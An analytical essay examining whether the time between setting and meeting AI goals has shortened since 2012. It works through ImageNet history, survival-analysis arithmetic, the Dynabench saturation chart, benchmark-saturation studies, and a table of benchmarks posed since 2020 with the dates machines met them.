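# The shrinking time between setting and meeting AI goals since 2012

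## What does it mean to time an AI goal?

Since AI research began in the 1950s, people have set goals for machines, such as beating the world chess champion, transcribing speech as accurately as a person, and naming the object in a photograph. For many of these goals, we now know when somebody proposed the goal and when a machine met it, so we can work out how long it took. Chess, Go and speech recognition all took decades.

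Many people now believe that AI goals set before about 2012 usually took decades to meet, while those set since then have often been met within a few years, and some within months. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) opens with a version of this claim, saying that machine-learning systems once needed decades to pass estimates of human performance on a test, but now routinely do so within a few years on newer tests.

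### Deep learning and the year 2012

The dividing year comes from the rise of deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems. A deep-learning system is a neural network, a series of simple calculations arranged in layers, and "deep" means that there are many layers. Each layer multiplies numbers from the previous layer by adjustable weights and passes on the results. The first layer receives the raw data, such as the colour values of each pixel in a photograph, and the last layer produces an answer. The weights start out roughly random. In training, the network produces answers for examples that people have already labelled. A procedure called backpropagation then works backwards through the layers, computes how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce it.

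Most of this was old by 2012. Kunihiko Fukushima had proposed a layered image-recognition network in 1980, and Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained one to read handwritten zip codes by 1989. But networks with many layers were hard to train. IEEE's *Deep Learning*, an overview of the field, attributes this to the "vanishing gradient" problem, in which the correction signal shrinks exponentially with depth. If each layer halves the signal, about a millionth of it is left after 20 layers, and the earliest layers learn almost nothing. So most computer-vision researchers designed the features a program should look for by hand, and used a learning algorithm only for the final sorting.

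The test that changed their minds was ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and collaborators released in 2009. An annual contest using it began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules. For each photograph, a program names up to five of 1,000 categories, and the answer counts as correct if the photograph's label is among them. A program's top-5 error is the share of photographs it gets wrong under this rule.

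The best entry had a top-5 error of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep network with 60 million weights, now called AlexNet. They had trained it in under a week on two consumer graphics cards. Its error was 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training images. The runner-up, which used older methods, had an error of 26.2%, no better than the 2011 winner. A year later the vast majority of entries were deep networks.

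Russakovsky and colleagues call 2012 a "turning point", which seems right for the field's methods, but it is less certain that progress sped up then. In *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on the pace of technology, estimates that AlexNet's jump was worth three years of progress at the earlier rate when measured by raw error, four by the logarithm of the error, and six by its reciprocal. That is a big step for one contest entry, but it falls short of the ten years the group was looking for as a sign of a sharp break. The earlier rate is also based on only two years of contests, so any of the three figures could be well off. And neural networks run on graphics cards had already won several smaller image contests in 2011 and 2012. The year is a convenient dividing line, but AlexNet's success doesn't guarantee that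 goals in chess, translation or mathematics were met any faster after it.

### Goals, benchmarks and intervals

A *goal* is a stated task with a threshold for success, so anyone can check whether a system has met it. For example, the task of recognising objects in photographs becomes a goal when the system must name the objects in the ImageNet contest with a top-5 error below 5.1%.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. ImageNet is a benchmark with no built-in target score, so people can set any number of goals for it by choosing different thresholds.

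An AI system can meet a goal without having the ability that the goal's author had in mind. Kiela and colleagues report that systems in 2021 scored above 90% on two standard benchmarks that test whether one sentence follows from another. On questions of the same kind that people had written specifically to fool such systems, the best could not get past 50%. A record of AI goals therefore shows when machines crossed stated thresholds, and it will list a goal as met even where everyone agrees that the machines still lacked the underlying skill.

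The *interval* is the time between someone posing a goal and a machine meeting it. A *cohort* is all the goals posed in the same period, such as the 1990s. The claim about 2012 is that goals in later cohorts have shorter intervals.

The *hazard* is the chance that a goal still unmet at the start of a year is met during that year. If forty goals are unmet on 1 January and machines meet two of them by 31 December, the hazard for that year is 5%. The word comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen. That event is usually a death or a breakdown, but here it is meeting a goal. A *base rate* is a hazard that a forecaster estimates from a class of past goals and uses as a starting point for a new one.

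### From a yearly chance to a half-life

Suppose the hazard is the same every year. Call it h. A goal then has a chance of 1 − h of surviving its first year unmet, (1 − h)² of surviving two years, and (1 − h)^t of surviving t years. When h is small this is very nearly e^(−ht), the curve that describes radioactive decay. The half-life is the time at which half the goals remain unmet, so set the curve equal to one half and solve for t:

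half-life = ln 2 / h ≈ 0.693 / h

A hazard of 5% a year gives a half-life of 0.693 / 0.05, or about 14 years. At 10% a year the half-life is about 7 years, and at 2% it is about 35. The formula is an approximation that gets worse as the hazard grows. At 50% a year it gives 1.4 years, but half the goals would be met after exactly one year. A monthly chance works better for goals that are met within months.

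Conversely, if half of a cohort's goals are met within 14 years, the hazard is about 5% a year, and if half are met within two years, it is about 29%. If the hazard within each cohort is constant, saying that intervals have shrunk from decades to a couple of years is roughly the same as saying that the yearly chance of meeting a goal has risen about sixfold.

If the hazard is constant, how long a goal has gone unmet does not affect how much longer it is likely to take. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explains this property of constant hazards with a radioactive atom, whose chance of decaying in the next minute does not depend on how long it has already lasted. Likewise, at a constant hazard of 5% a year, a goal set forty years ago and still unmet has the same median remaining wait, 14 years, as a goal set today.

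Constant hazards also produce a wide spread of intervals. If each unmet goal has a 5% chance of being met each year, about five out of a hundred will be met in the first year, and about ten will remain unmet after 45 years. People who remember only those five goals will get the opposite impression from people who remember only those ten, even though the process never changed. This is one reason a few famous examples cannot settle whether anything has changed since 2012.

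Real goals differ in difficulty. Imagine a cohort in which half the goals have a hazard of 20% a year and the other half 2%. In the first year the hazard for the whole cohort is 11%. After ten years, machines have met most of the easy goals, so most of those left are hard, and the cohort's hazard has dropped to about 4% although no individual goal has become harder. Ord notes the same effect in a mixture of people of differing ability, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) covers it at length for AI systems. Both works concern how an AI system's chance of success falls as a task gets longer, not how it changes over calendar years. Ord has since given up the constant hazard for that purpose, but the arithmetic still holds. A fair comparison of goals therefore needs cohorts of similar age, because a set of new goals will tend to show a higher hazard than a set of thirty-year-old survivors,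 even if the two cohorts were equally hard when they began.

### One achievement, many intervals

Somebody has to choose the two dates that the discussion so far has taken as given. Image classification shows how much the measured time depends on that choice.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that machines took over 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person, and 3 more to reach that of a trained one. It counts from LeNet, an early network, in 1998 to AlexNet, which reached untrained level in 2012, and then to 2015, when machines reached trained level. The 14 years is a minimum because AI Impacts did not know when the first successful image classifier appeared. Counting from Fukushima's 1980 proposal would make it 32 years.

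A different and equally sensible count starts in 2009, when the ImageNet photographs came out. Machines passed the trained human's score in February 2015, when He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, reported a top-5 error of 4.94% against the human's 5.1%. That makes about six years in all. Other starting points give other answers, all with the same finish:

| Start of the count | Interval to February 2015 |
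|---|---|
| LeNet, an early image-recognition network (1998) | about 17 years |
| First PASCAL VOC contest, a smaller forerunner of ImageNet's (2005) | about 10 years |
| Release of the ImageNet photographs (2009) | about 6 years |
| First ImageNet contest (2010) | about 5 years |
| Publication of the 5.1% human score (September 2014) | 5 months |

The last row is the strangest, but on a strict reading of the definition it is the correct one, because a goal needs a threshold and nobody could aim at 5.1% before Russakovsky and colleagues published the figure. That doesn't mean object recognition took only five months to solve. If a list dates older goals from when someone first imagined the task and newer goals from the release of a benchmark, the intervals will appear to shrink even if they wouldn't when measured consistently.

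The finishing date is just as uncertain. AI Impacts' "untrained person" is the median of five people, who got between 74% and 89% of the photographs right, with a median of 81%. The winning program of 2011 did slightly better than the weakest of the five, but no contest entry beat the strongest until 2014. Machines therefore matched an untrained person in 2011, 2012 or 2014, depending on whether the standard is the weakest, median or strongest of the five.

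The trained person's score has a similar weakness, since it comes from one person who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. A second annotator, who practised on only 100, had an error of 12.0%, and the 2013 contest winner already did slightly better. Russakovsky and colleagues also took about 200 images that both people had labelled and counted an image as correct if either had got it right. By that measure, the pair had an error of 2.4%, less than half that of He and colleagues' network. Sampling error on 1,500 images also gives the 5.1% score a margin of about one percentage point either way, so the 2015 network's 0.16-point lead could easily be luck.

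The labels used for scoring are also in doubt. Russakovsky and colleagues judged about 0.3% of the labels in their sample to be wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked ImageNet's validation images, which are separate from the contest's test images. They found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect and that a third of the images showed objects from more than one category. The five-guess rule reduces the effect of some of these problems. But the threshold is 5%, and the share of wrong labels may be higher than that, so the date when machines reached human level is uncertain by a few years.

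The choice of dates distorts the recent end of the record most, because recent goals were met faster. A difference of a few years hardly matters for a goal that took forty years, but it can equal the entire interval for one that took three.

### Why forecasters need the interval

Past intervals matter mainly because people use them to predict general AI, meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. No one has built general AI before, so one approach borrows a base rate from other things that researchers have tried to build. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) takes this approach, treating the yearly chance of success as unknown and, in the simplest version, constant.

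The result depends heavily on the hazard rate. A goal has a 40% chance of being met within ten years if the hazard is 5% a year, and an 89% chance if it is 20%. If the hazard for AI goals has climbed from about 5% to about 20%, an average since the 1950s describes neither period, and a forecaster who relies on it will expect general AI too late.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If intervals have shortened only because people now set goals closer to what machines can already do, applying the hazard of last year's benchmarks to general AI would make the forecast far too early. General AI is not that kind of goal. It is about as old as the field, and so far it has behaved like the goals that go unmet for a long time.

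## Where does the claim of shrinking intervals come from?

The claim owes much of its popularity to a chart from the makers of Dynabench, a website that Facebook (now Meta) launched in September 2020. On Dynabench, people write questions meant to fool an AI system, and the ones that fool it go into the next version of the test. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) presents this as a solution to benchmarks becoming too easy too quickly. As evidence, it gives the time AI systems took to match or beat people on three benchmarks: about 18 years for MNIST (handwritten digits), about six for ImageNet, and about one for GLUE (language-understanding tasks).

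Kiela and colleagues published the chart in their 2021 paper on Dynabench, and an article in *Science* reused it in 2022. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* included a similar chart covering 1998 to 2024, which Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues reprinted in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, makes the stronger claim that tests meant to stay hard for years last only months.

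### How the chart works

The chart puts very different tests on one scale. Each curve starts at −1, which stands for the best score in the paper that introduced the benchmark, and 0 stands for the human score. In 2023 Kiela and three co-authors updated the chart in *Plotting Progress in AI*, a post for the company Contextual AI, and gave the formula:

scaled score = (score − human score) / |first score − human score|

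Suppose the first system scores 60% and people score 90%. A later system that scores 75% has closed half the gap, so it is plotted at −0.5. When a curve reaches 0, machines have met the goal of matching the human score. Kiela and colleagues call this "saturation", although a benchmark can still separate good systems from better ones after that.

The scale doesn't show how far the first systems were from human scores. If people score 90% on two tests, and the first systems score 30% on one and 80% on the other, both curves start at −1. But machines that gain five points a year on each test will take 12 years to match people on the first and two years on the second. Readers therefore can't tell from the chart whether a steep curve reflects fast progress or a small initial gap.

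### Different starts, similar finishes

Meta AI gives intervals for three benchmarks. The table adds three more from the chart and its update, counting from each benchmark's release.

| Benchmark | Task | Released | Machines reached the human score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | Transcribing telephone conversations | early 1990s | 2016 | almost 25 years |
| MNIST | Reading handwritten digits | 1998 | about 2016 | about 18 years |
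| ImageNet | Naming objects in photographs | 2009 | 2015 | about 6 years |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Answering questions about a passage | 2016 | 2018 | about 1½ years |
| GLUE | Nine language tasks | 2018 | 2019 | about 1 year |
| SuperGLUE | Harder language tasks | 2019 | 2021 | under 2 years |

The interval for Switchboard ends in October 2016, when Microsoft announced that its system made no more errors than professional transcribers. The interval for SQuAD ends in January 2018, when systems from Alibaba and Microsoft passed the human score for exactly matching the reference answer. Other choices of endpoint would move both dates by a year or so.

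The intervals shrink from decades to a year or two, but nearly all of that variation comes from when each benchmark was released. The release dates span more than 25 years, while machines reached the human score on all six benchmarks between 2015 and 2021. In any list of goals that machines met within the same few years, the older goals will have taken longer.

A burst of progress in the late 2010s that met old and new goals alike would be enough to produce the chart. This would be a *period effect*, a change that affects every unmet goal at a given date, regardless of when it was set. The speed-up would be real, but it would not mean that a goal set in 2019 was easier to meet than one set in 1998, only that it was set when progress was faster.

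SuperGLUE doesn't quite fit the trend. Its creators built it as a longer-lasting replacement for GLUE, but Contextual AI reports that machines caught up with humans on it even faster. Counting from release, however, machines took about 20 months on SuperGLUE, from May 2019 to January 2021, and about 14 months on GLUE. Both times were still short by older standards. Kiela and colleagues recall that GLUE's creators had thought it beyond the methods of the time.

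### The 2023 update

By 2023 Kiela and his co-authors considered their chart "hopelessly outdated" and added newer language benchmarks, including HellaSwag (picking the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Machines had nearly solved HellaSwag. Only BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of tasks on which earlier language models had done worse than people, still had relatively low scores.

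The new curves were slightly less steep than those for GLUE and SuperGLUE. Contextual AI attributes this to two changes. Researchers had built much harder tests because systems had beaten the earlier ones so quickly. They had also begun to test models with few or no worked examples, whereas earlier systems had first trained on the benchmark's own examples. The newer intervals are therefore not strictly comparable with the older ones.

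Even so, the slower curves count against the strongest form of the claim, that intervals have shortened steadily. If they had, benchmarks from 2020 and 2021 should have had steeper curves than those from 2018 and 2019. Instead, people made the tests harder, and the tests lasted somewhat longer. The update supports a drop from decades to years, and Contextual AI still sees a large difference between the old benchmarks and the new. But the update does not show that intervals kept falling after that drop. Whether they did depends on how goals set since 2020 have fared.

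### Twelve benchmarks

With the additions, the chart holds only 12 benchmarks, listed in Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024). MNIST, ImageNet and Switchboard test image or speech recognition. The other nine use text, including code and mathematics problems, and all date from 2016 or later.

So the chart compares old tests of perception with new tests of text. Perhaps machines now meet all sorts of goals faster, or perhaps researchers were bound to meet text benchmarks quickly once they had large language models, which learn from huge amounts of writing and can then attempt many different tasks. The chart can't distinguish between these explanations because it includes no language goals from the 1990s or perception goals from the 2020s. It also leaves out chess, Go and machine translation, some of the best-known goals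 from before 2012.

Kiela and colleagues picked "popular" benchmarks for the first version of the chart and "well-known" ones for the update. That is reasonable for an illustration, but benchmarks often become well known because many teams compete on them and their scores keep rising. A benchmark also needs a human score and a series of results to appear on the chart, which excludes those that researchers tried once and dropped.

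Kiela and colleagues had slower benchmarks available, but none of them is on the chart. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, did barely better than guessing on Adversarial NLI, a set of questions that people had written to fool earlier systems. On Dynabench's first four tasks, between 33% and 44% of the questions that people submitted led to confirmed mistakes. In 2023 Contextual AI still described the site's datasets as far from solved. These benchmarks are unusual too, because people designed them to defeat the best systems of the day, but a chart built from them would have given a very different impression.

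Stanford's index has had a similar problem. In *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*, a Stanford HAI interview about an earlier edition, a team member says they examined about 50 benchmarks and included over 20 in the report. Most had improved very little that year, and the team left some out for that reason. ImageNet had stalled, with a top score of 91% in 2021 that rose by only 0.1 percentage points in 2022. A benchmark can stall because scores are near the maximum or because systems have stopped improving well below it. Leaving out the second kind makes progress look more uniform than it is.

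### Do ordinary benchmarks behave the same way?

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) goes beyond the famous examples, using results from 2008 to mid-2021 for 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision. The results came from Papers with Code, a public website that collected scores from research papers.

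Only 1,935 of these benchmarks, about half, had results from three or more dates. The rest have hardly any history from which to measure an interval. Some results are missing because the website didn't record them. Ott and colleagues estimate that it held only about a third of all record-setting scores, but they also think that many benchmarks never became widely used.

Research effort is also very uneven. Among language datasets that first appeared on the website in 2018, the most popular 22% featured in as many papers as all the others combined. In Ott and colleagues' samples, the median number of papers was 14 for popular datasets and two for neglected ones. More papers mean more attempts, which should shorten the interval even if the task is no easier. The intervals on Kiela and colleagues' chart are therefore probably a poor guide to how soon machines will meet a goal that few people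 are working on.

For benchmarks with at least five record scores spread over a year or more, Ott and colleagues drew curves of the best score over time. There were 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, because some benchmarks measure performance in several ways. An algorithm then sorted the curves by shape:

| Shape of the curve | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early plateau | 378 | 35% |
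| Stagnation followed by a burst | 241 | 22% |

The early plateaus best fit the popular idea that machines master a benchmark soon after its release. They make up about a third of the curves, and the full set of curves comes from only a sixth of the benchmarks. Ott and colleagues conclude that a large share of benchmarks quickly approached saturation, especially in recent years, but that progress on individual tasks followed no clear pattern.

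Ott and colleagues' counts can't show how many goals machines met, because their curves don't include human scores. They scaled each curve from the benchmark's lowest result to its highest, so a benchmark on which no system gets above 40% can have the same curve as one on which the best system gets 99%. They note that a plateau may mean machines have hit the test's ceiling, methods have stopped improving, or researchers have lost interest. From 2019, researchers reported no new records on many language benchmarks and no results at all on some, which any of these could explain.

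Ott and colleagues also stretched or squeezed every curve to the same length to compare shapes, so the sorting doesn't account for how long the curves originally were. An "early" plateau is early relative to the benchmark's own history, and could have begun after three months or three years. This makes the study better evidence about how unusual the famous benchmarks are than about whether intervals have shrunk.

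### Measuring saturation directly

A better test would apply one measure to benchmarks of different ages. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) does this for 60 text benchmarks that were between one month and nine and a half years old. It defines a benchmark as *saturated* when the best systems score close to the highest score that seems achievable and the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. This definition does not use human scores.

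Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best systems with the random error in the scores. Let s₁ be the best score, s₅ the fifth best, both written as fractions, and n the number of test questions. The error in the gap is roughly

SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

and the index is

S = e^(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

If the five systems tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the error, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7, which happens when the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors.

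MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems. The best system scores 99.2% and the fifth best 98.2%, a gap of one percentage point. The formula gives an error of about 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. A high index is appropriate here because these systems have almost no room left to improve.

But Akhtar and colleagues' formula divides by √n, whereas the textbook error for a test score divides by n. They chose √n to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. With the textbook version, the error for MATH-500 is only 0.7 points and its index drops to 0.14, which they would class as low. When they checked their choice across all 60 benchmarks, the ranking from most to least saturated stayed much the same (correlation 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks remained in the same one of five saturation bands. Comparisons between benchmarks are therefore more trustworthy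 than any count of how many are saturated.

By their preferred formula, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, 14 of them with an index of 0.9 or above. Age made surprisingly little difference. Of the benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The average index was 0.51 for the youngest group, 0.52 for the middle group and 0.60 for the oldest.

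The difference in saturation between young and old benchmarks is not statistically significant. Co-author Shubham Singh posted a copy of *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* with a chart that divides the benchmarks by age into four groups of 15. Together with the published percentages, the chart suggests that about 9 of 21 young benchmarks and 12 of 22 old ones were saturated. With groups this small, the 12-point difference has a margin of error of about 30 points either way. Saturation could rise steeply with age or not at all, and it would be hard to tell which from these data.

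Akhtar and colleagues also found no meaningful difference in how long benchmarks with public and private answers lasted. Private ones should last longer if fast results come mainly from test answers leaking into the text used to train AI systems, as many people suspect. However, the sample had only four private benchmarks, or eight according to Singh's copy, so the study would have missed anything but a very large effect.

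### What a constant hazard would predict

Small as the samples are, they allow a rough test of a constant hazard, with saturation in place of meeting a goal. Suppose the young group is a year old on average. Since 42.9% of it is saturated, 57.1% of benchmarks get through a year unsaturated, and the share that gets through five years is

0.571⁵ ≈ 0.06

About 94% of benchmarks should then be saturated by the age of five. That is 21 of the 22 old ones, but Akhtar and colleagues found about 12. The difference would be smaller if the young benchmarks were older on average, but even if all of them were almost two years old, the model would predict 75%, which is still more than they found. With so few benchmarks, luck may explain some of the shortfall, but probably not all of it.

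The calculation also works in reverse. If 54.5% of benchmarks had saturated after five years, the hazard would be about 15% a year. The old benchmarks are all more than five years old, so their average hazard must have been lower than that. The young ones appear to saturate at about 43% a year, almost three times the 15% rate.

That would be expected if newer benchmarks saturate faster, so the study can be read as supporting the claim. But as with goals of mixed difficulty, the hazard would also fall with age if some benchmarks were easier than others. Akhtar and colleagues did find that benchmarks written by experts tended to stay unsaturated longer than others of similar age. Two of these, BIG-Bench Hard and the puzzle test ARC-AGI, were still unsaturated after years of use.

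Akhtar and colleagues' sample may also be missing old benchmarks. They drew most of it from 61 company reports published between January 2022 and November 2025, and included a benchmark from these reports only if it appeared in at least five. They also required up-to-date results. AI companies have less reason to report a test that no longer separates the best systems, so benchmarks that had saturated and dropped out of use before 2022 had little chance of being included.

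A constant hazard would leave 6% of the old benchmarks unsaturated. If the 10 unsaturated ones are that 6%, the original group had about 160 members, and some 140 saturated ones are missing from the sample. If the young group is nearly two years old on average, the number missing falls to about 20. Either figure is believable, because Ott and colleagues found thousands of benchmarks and little continued use of most of them. But GLUE, SuperGLUE and SQuAD 2.0 are still in the sample, so famous benchmarks can stay in it long after machines have beaten the human score.

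The most serious problem is that the index measures how closely the leading scores cluster, not how well systems do the task. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99, one of the clearest cases of saturation by this measure, yet its top systems score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues themselves suggest that these systems have stalled rather than completed the task.

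Scores will also cluster if the leading companies' models are about equally good. Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 the top four companies were within 25 points of each other on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by human votes. A 25-point lead means winning about 54 of every 100 votes. Models this evenly matched could get nearly the same score on a new test, which would then count as saturated on the index immediately, no matter how many questions they got wrong.

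Clusters of models can also break up. In slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite the first version of ARC-AGI, where models had similar scores until a new approach scored higher. The constant-hazard calculation assumes that a saturated benchmark stays saturated. If benchmarks can move in and out of saturation, roughly half might be saturated at any age, which is close to what Akhtar and colleagues found. This seems the most likely explanation for why the saturated share in their data varied little with age. If it is right, that pattern reveals very little about intervals.

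Measuring intervals would require a fixed threshold for each benchmark and the date when a system first crossed it. It would also require a list of benchmarks drawn up when they were released, so that forgotten and unbeaten ones are counted too.

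## How quickly have goals set since 2020 been met?

Nobody drew up such a list in 2020, so the table below was compiled with hindsight. It has 16 well-known goals, two from 2019 and the rest from 2020 onwards. Five were still unmet at their latest published score. If a test came with a threshold or a measured human score, the table uses that figure. Otherwise it uses 90% of the marks, shown with an asterisk. The 90% is arbitrary, but using 80% or 95% would change only a few dates and not which goals count as met.

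| Goal | Posed | Threshold | First score | Met, or latest score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2019 | gold medal | 28 of 42 points (2024) | July 2025 | about 6 years |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | Nov 2019 | 85% | about 20% (2020) | Dec 2024 | 5 years 1 month |
| MMLU (exam questions) | Sept 2020 | 89.8% | 43.9% | Dec 2023 | 3 years 3 months |
| MATH (contest problems) | March 2021 | 90% | 6.9% | Sept 2024 | 3 years 6 months |
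| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Nov 2023 | 81.2% | 39% | Dec 2024 | 1 year 1 month |
| MMMU (college questions with images) | Nov 2023 | 88.6% | 56% | unmet: 88.2% (Feb 2026) | over 2 years 2 months |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | April 2024 | 72.4% | 12.2% | March 2026 | 1 year 11 months |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | Aug 2024 | 90%* | 33.2% | by June 2026 | at most 1 year 10 months |
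| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | Sept 2024 | 90%* | 21% | Dec 2025 | 1 year 3 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | Jan 2025 | 90%* | 8% | unmet: 74.2% (Nov 2026) | over 1 year 9 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder grid puzzles) | March 2025 | 85% | under 5% | by June 2026 | at most 1 year 3 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | July 2025 | 90%* | under 10% | by Sept 2026 | about 1 year 2 months |
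| ClockBench (reading clocks) | Sept 2025 | 90.1% | 13% | unmet: 50.6% (March 2026) | over 6 months |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | Oct 2025 | 90%* | 2.5% | unmet: 41.3% (Nov 2026) | over 1 year |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | March 2026 | human efficiency | under 1% | by Sept 2026 | under 6 months |
| Epoch AI's own work | Oct 2026 | staff standard | 65% of requirements | unmet: about 82% (Nov 2026) | about 1 month |

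### Exams and mathematics problems

MMLU and MATH both come from a group led by Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GPT-3 got 43.9% of them right in 2020, where guessing would give 25%, and the group estimated that experts in each subject would get 89.8%. Google's Gemini Ultra reached 90.0% in December 2023. Google had the model answer each question 32 times and took the most common answer when enough of the answers agreed. In the usual format, with five worked examples and a single answer, it scored 83.7%. No model matched the expert estimate in that format until 2024.

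For MATH, the date depends even more on whose score is the standard. A computer-science student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist scored 90%. Google's Minerva passed the student's score in June 2022, after 15 months. OpenAI's o1 passed the medallist's score, which the table uses as the standard, in September 2024, after 42 months.

GPQA came next, in November 2023. Its questions cover biology, physics and chemistry, and people without training in the subject get most of them wrong, even with a search engine. Stanford HAI reports that experts score 81.2% on Diamond, the hardest subset, and that OpenAI's o3 was the first model to beat them, with 87.7% in late 2024. But the expert figure is probably too high, because GPQA selected the Diamond questions partly because experts had answered them correctly. PhD-holders recruited by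 OpenAI scored about 70%, which o1 had already passed in September 2024. By that standard, the goal was met in ten months instead of thirteen.

The best models now have little left to gain on GPQA. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released around the start of September 2026, reports a score of 96.0%. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' explanation of how it compares models, now lists GPQA Diamond as a "legacy" test, along with a 500-question version of MATH and a harder successor to MMLU.

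Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released the FrontierMath math benchmark in November 2024. Its problems can take specialists hours or days, and the best models at the time solved under 2% of them. The mathematician Terence Tao, who had seen some of the hardest problems, expected AI to take at least several years to solve them. Epoch AI added an even harder section, Tier 4, in July 2025. About 14 months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4.

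AI nearly met the goal within a year. Claude Fable 5, from the AI company Anthropic, scored 87.8% on the same revised version, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model came out on 9 June, a month before Tier 4's first anniversary. The people who wrote these problems already knew all the answers, so solving them is a different kind of goal from solving an open problem in mathematics.

### Three generations of puzzles

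In 2019, François Chollet, a researcher at Google, published the first ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles. In June 2024 a new contest, the ARC Prize, offered its main award for a score of 85%, and that December an early version of o3 scored 87.5%. That was five years after the first puzzles were published and six months after the 85% threshold was set.

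OpenAI's result didn't win the prize. Winners had to make their program public, and it had to run offline on a limited computing budget, whereas o3 was a closed model that used a great deal of computing power. The best eligible program in 2024 scored 53.5%. The goal without these restrictions was therefore met well before the one that carried the prize.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with harder puzzles and the same 85% threshold. Early models scored under 5%. By February 2026, 11 months after the test's release, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%, according to Stanford HAI. Claude Fable 5 later passed the threshold with 89.2%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0%. The contest's rules again limited the programs entered, and the best entry in 2025 scored 24%.

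ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player has to discover the aim by experimenting, and the score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a person. The leading models began below 1%. By early September GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%, using fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI ran it with its own software, which changes two settings, but says it did not design the changes for this test. The final jump was sudden, since Claude Opus 5, a recent rival, had scored only 30.2%.

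These three goals are the clearest evidence in the table that intervals are shrinking. One organisation oversaw all three, and the time to meet them fell from five years to about 15 months to under six months. But the evidence is narrow, because a company that works hard on the second test is likely to be better prepared for the third.

### Tasks done on a computer

SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model gets the code and a description of the problem, and has to write a change that passes the project's tests. OpenAI released this checked version of an older benchmark in August 2024, when GPT-4o solved 33.2%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% in June 2026, and the earlier Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, according to a table in R&D World (2026).

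Scores on this benchmark also depend on the software around the model, which lets it open files and run commands. Stanford HAI gives a top score of 76.8% in February 2026 on a leaderboard where every model used the same simple software. It also says in the same report that performance came "close to 100%" in 2025, but that figure is relative to a human baseline, not the share of problems solved. Reading it as a raw score would put the date the goal was met about half a year too early.

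OSWorld consists of 369 everyday computer tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. People complete 72.4% of them. The best model completed 12.2% in April 2024, and GPT-5.4 passed the human score with 75.0% in March 2026. Claude Mythos 5 had reached 85.0% by June. The recent scores come from a corrected version of the benchmark, while the human score comes from the original, so the date when a model first passed it could be off by a month or two. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 89.3% for its newest model, but on OSWorld 2.1, which is a different test.

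In CORE-Bench, an AI system receives the code and data behind a published scientific paper and has to reproduce the results. At the hardest level, it must also install whatever the code needs. A system built on GPT-4o succeeded on 21% of these hardest tasks in September 2024. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% under automatic grading, and 95% after the benchmark's makers checked the answers by hand and found that the grader had rejected correct ones. The same model had scored only 42% with the software the makers had written for the benchmark, so better software did more to meet the goal than any single new model.

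### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for secondary-school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In 2019 a group of researchers including Daniel Selsam and Leonardo de Moura proposed the IMO Grand Challenge, to build an AI that wins a gold medal. The AI would have to receive the problems and answer them in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It would have the same time as the students and get no partial credit, and anyone would have to be able to download and rerun it.

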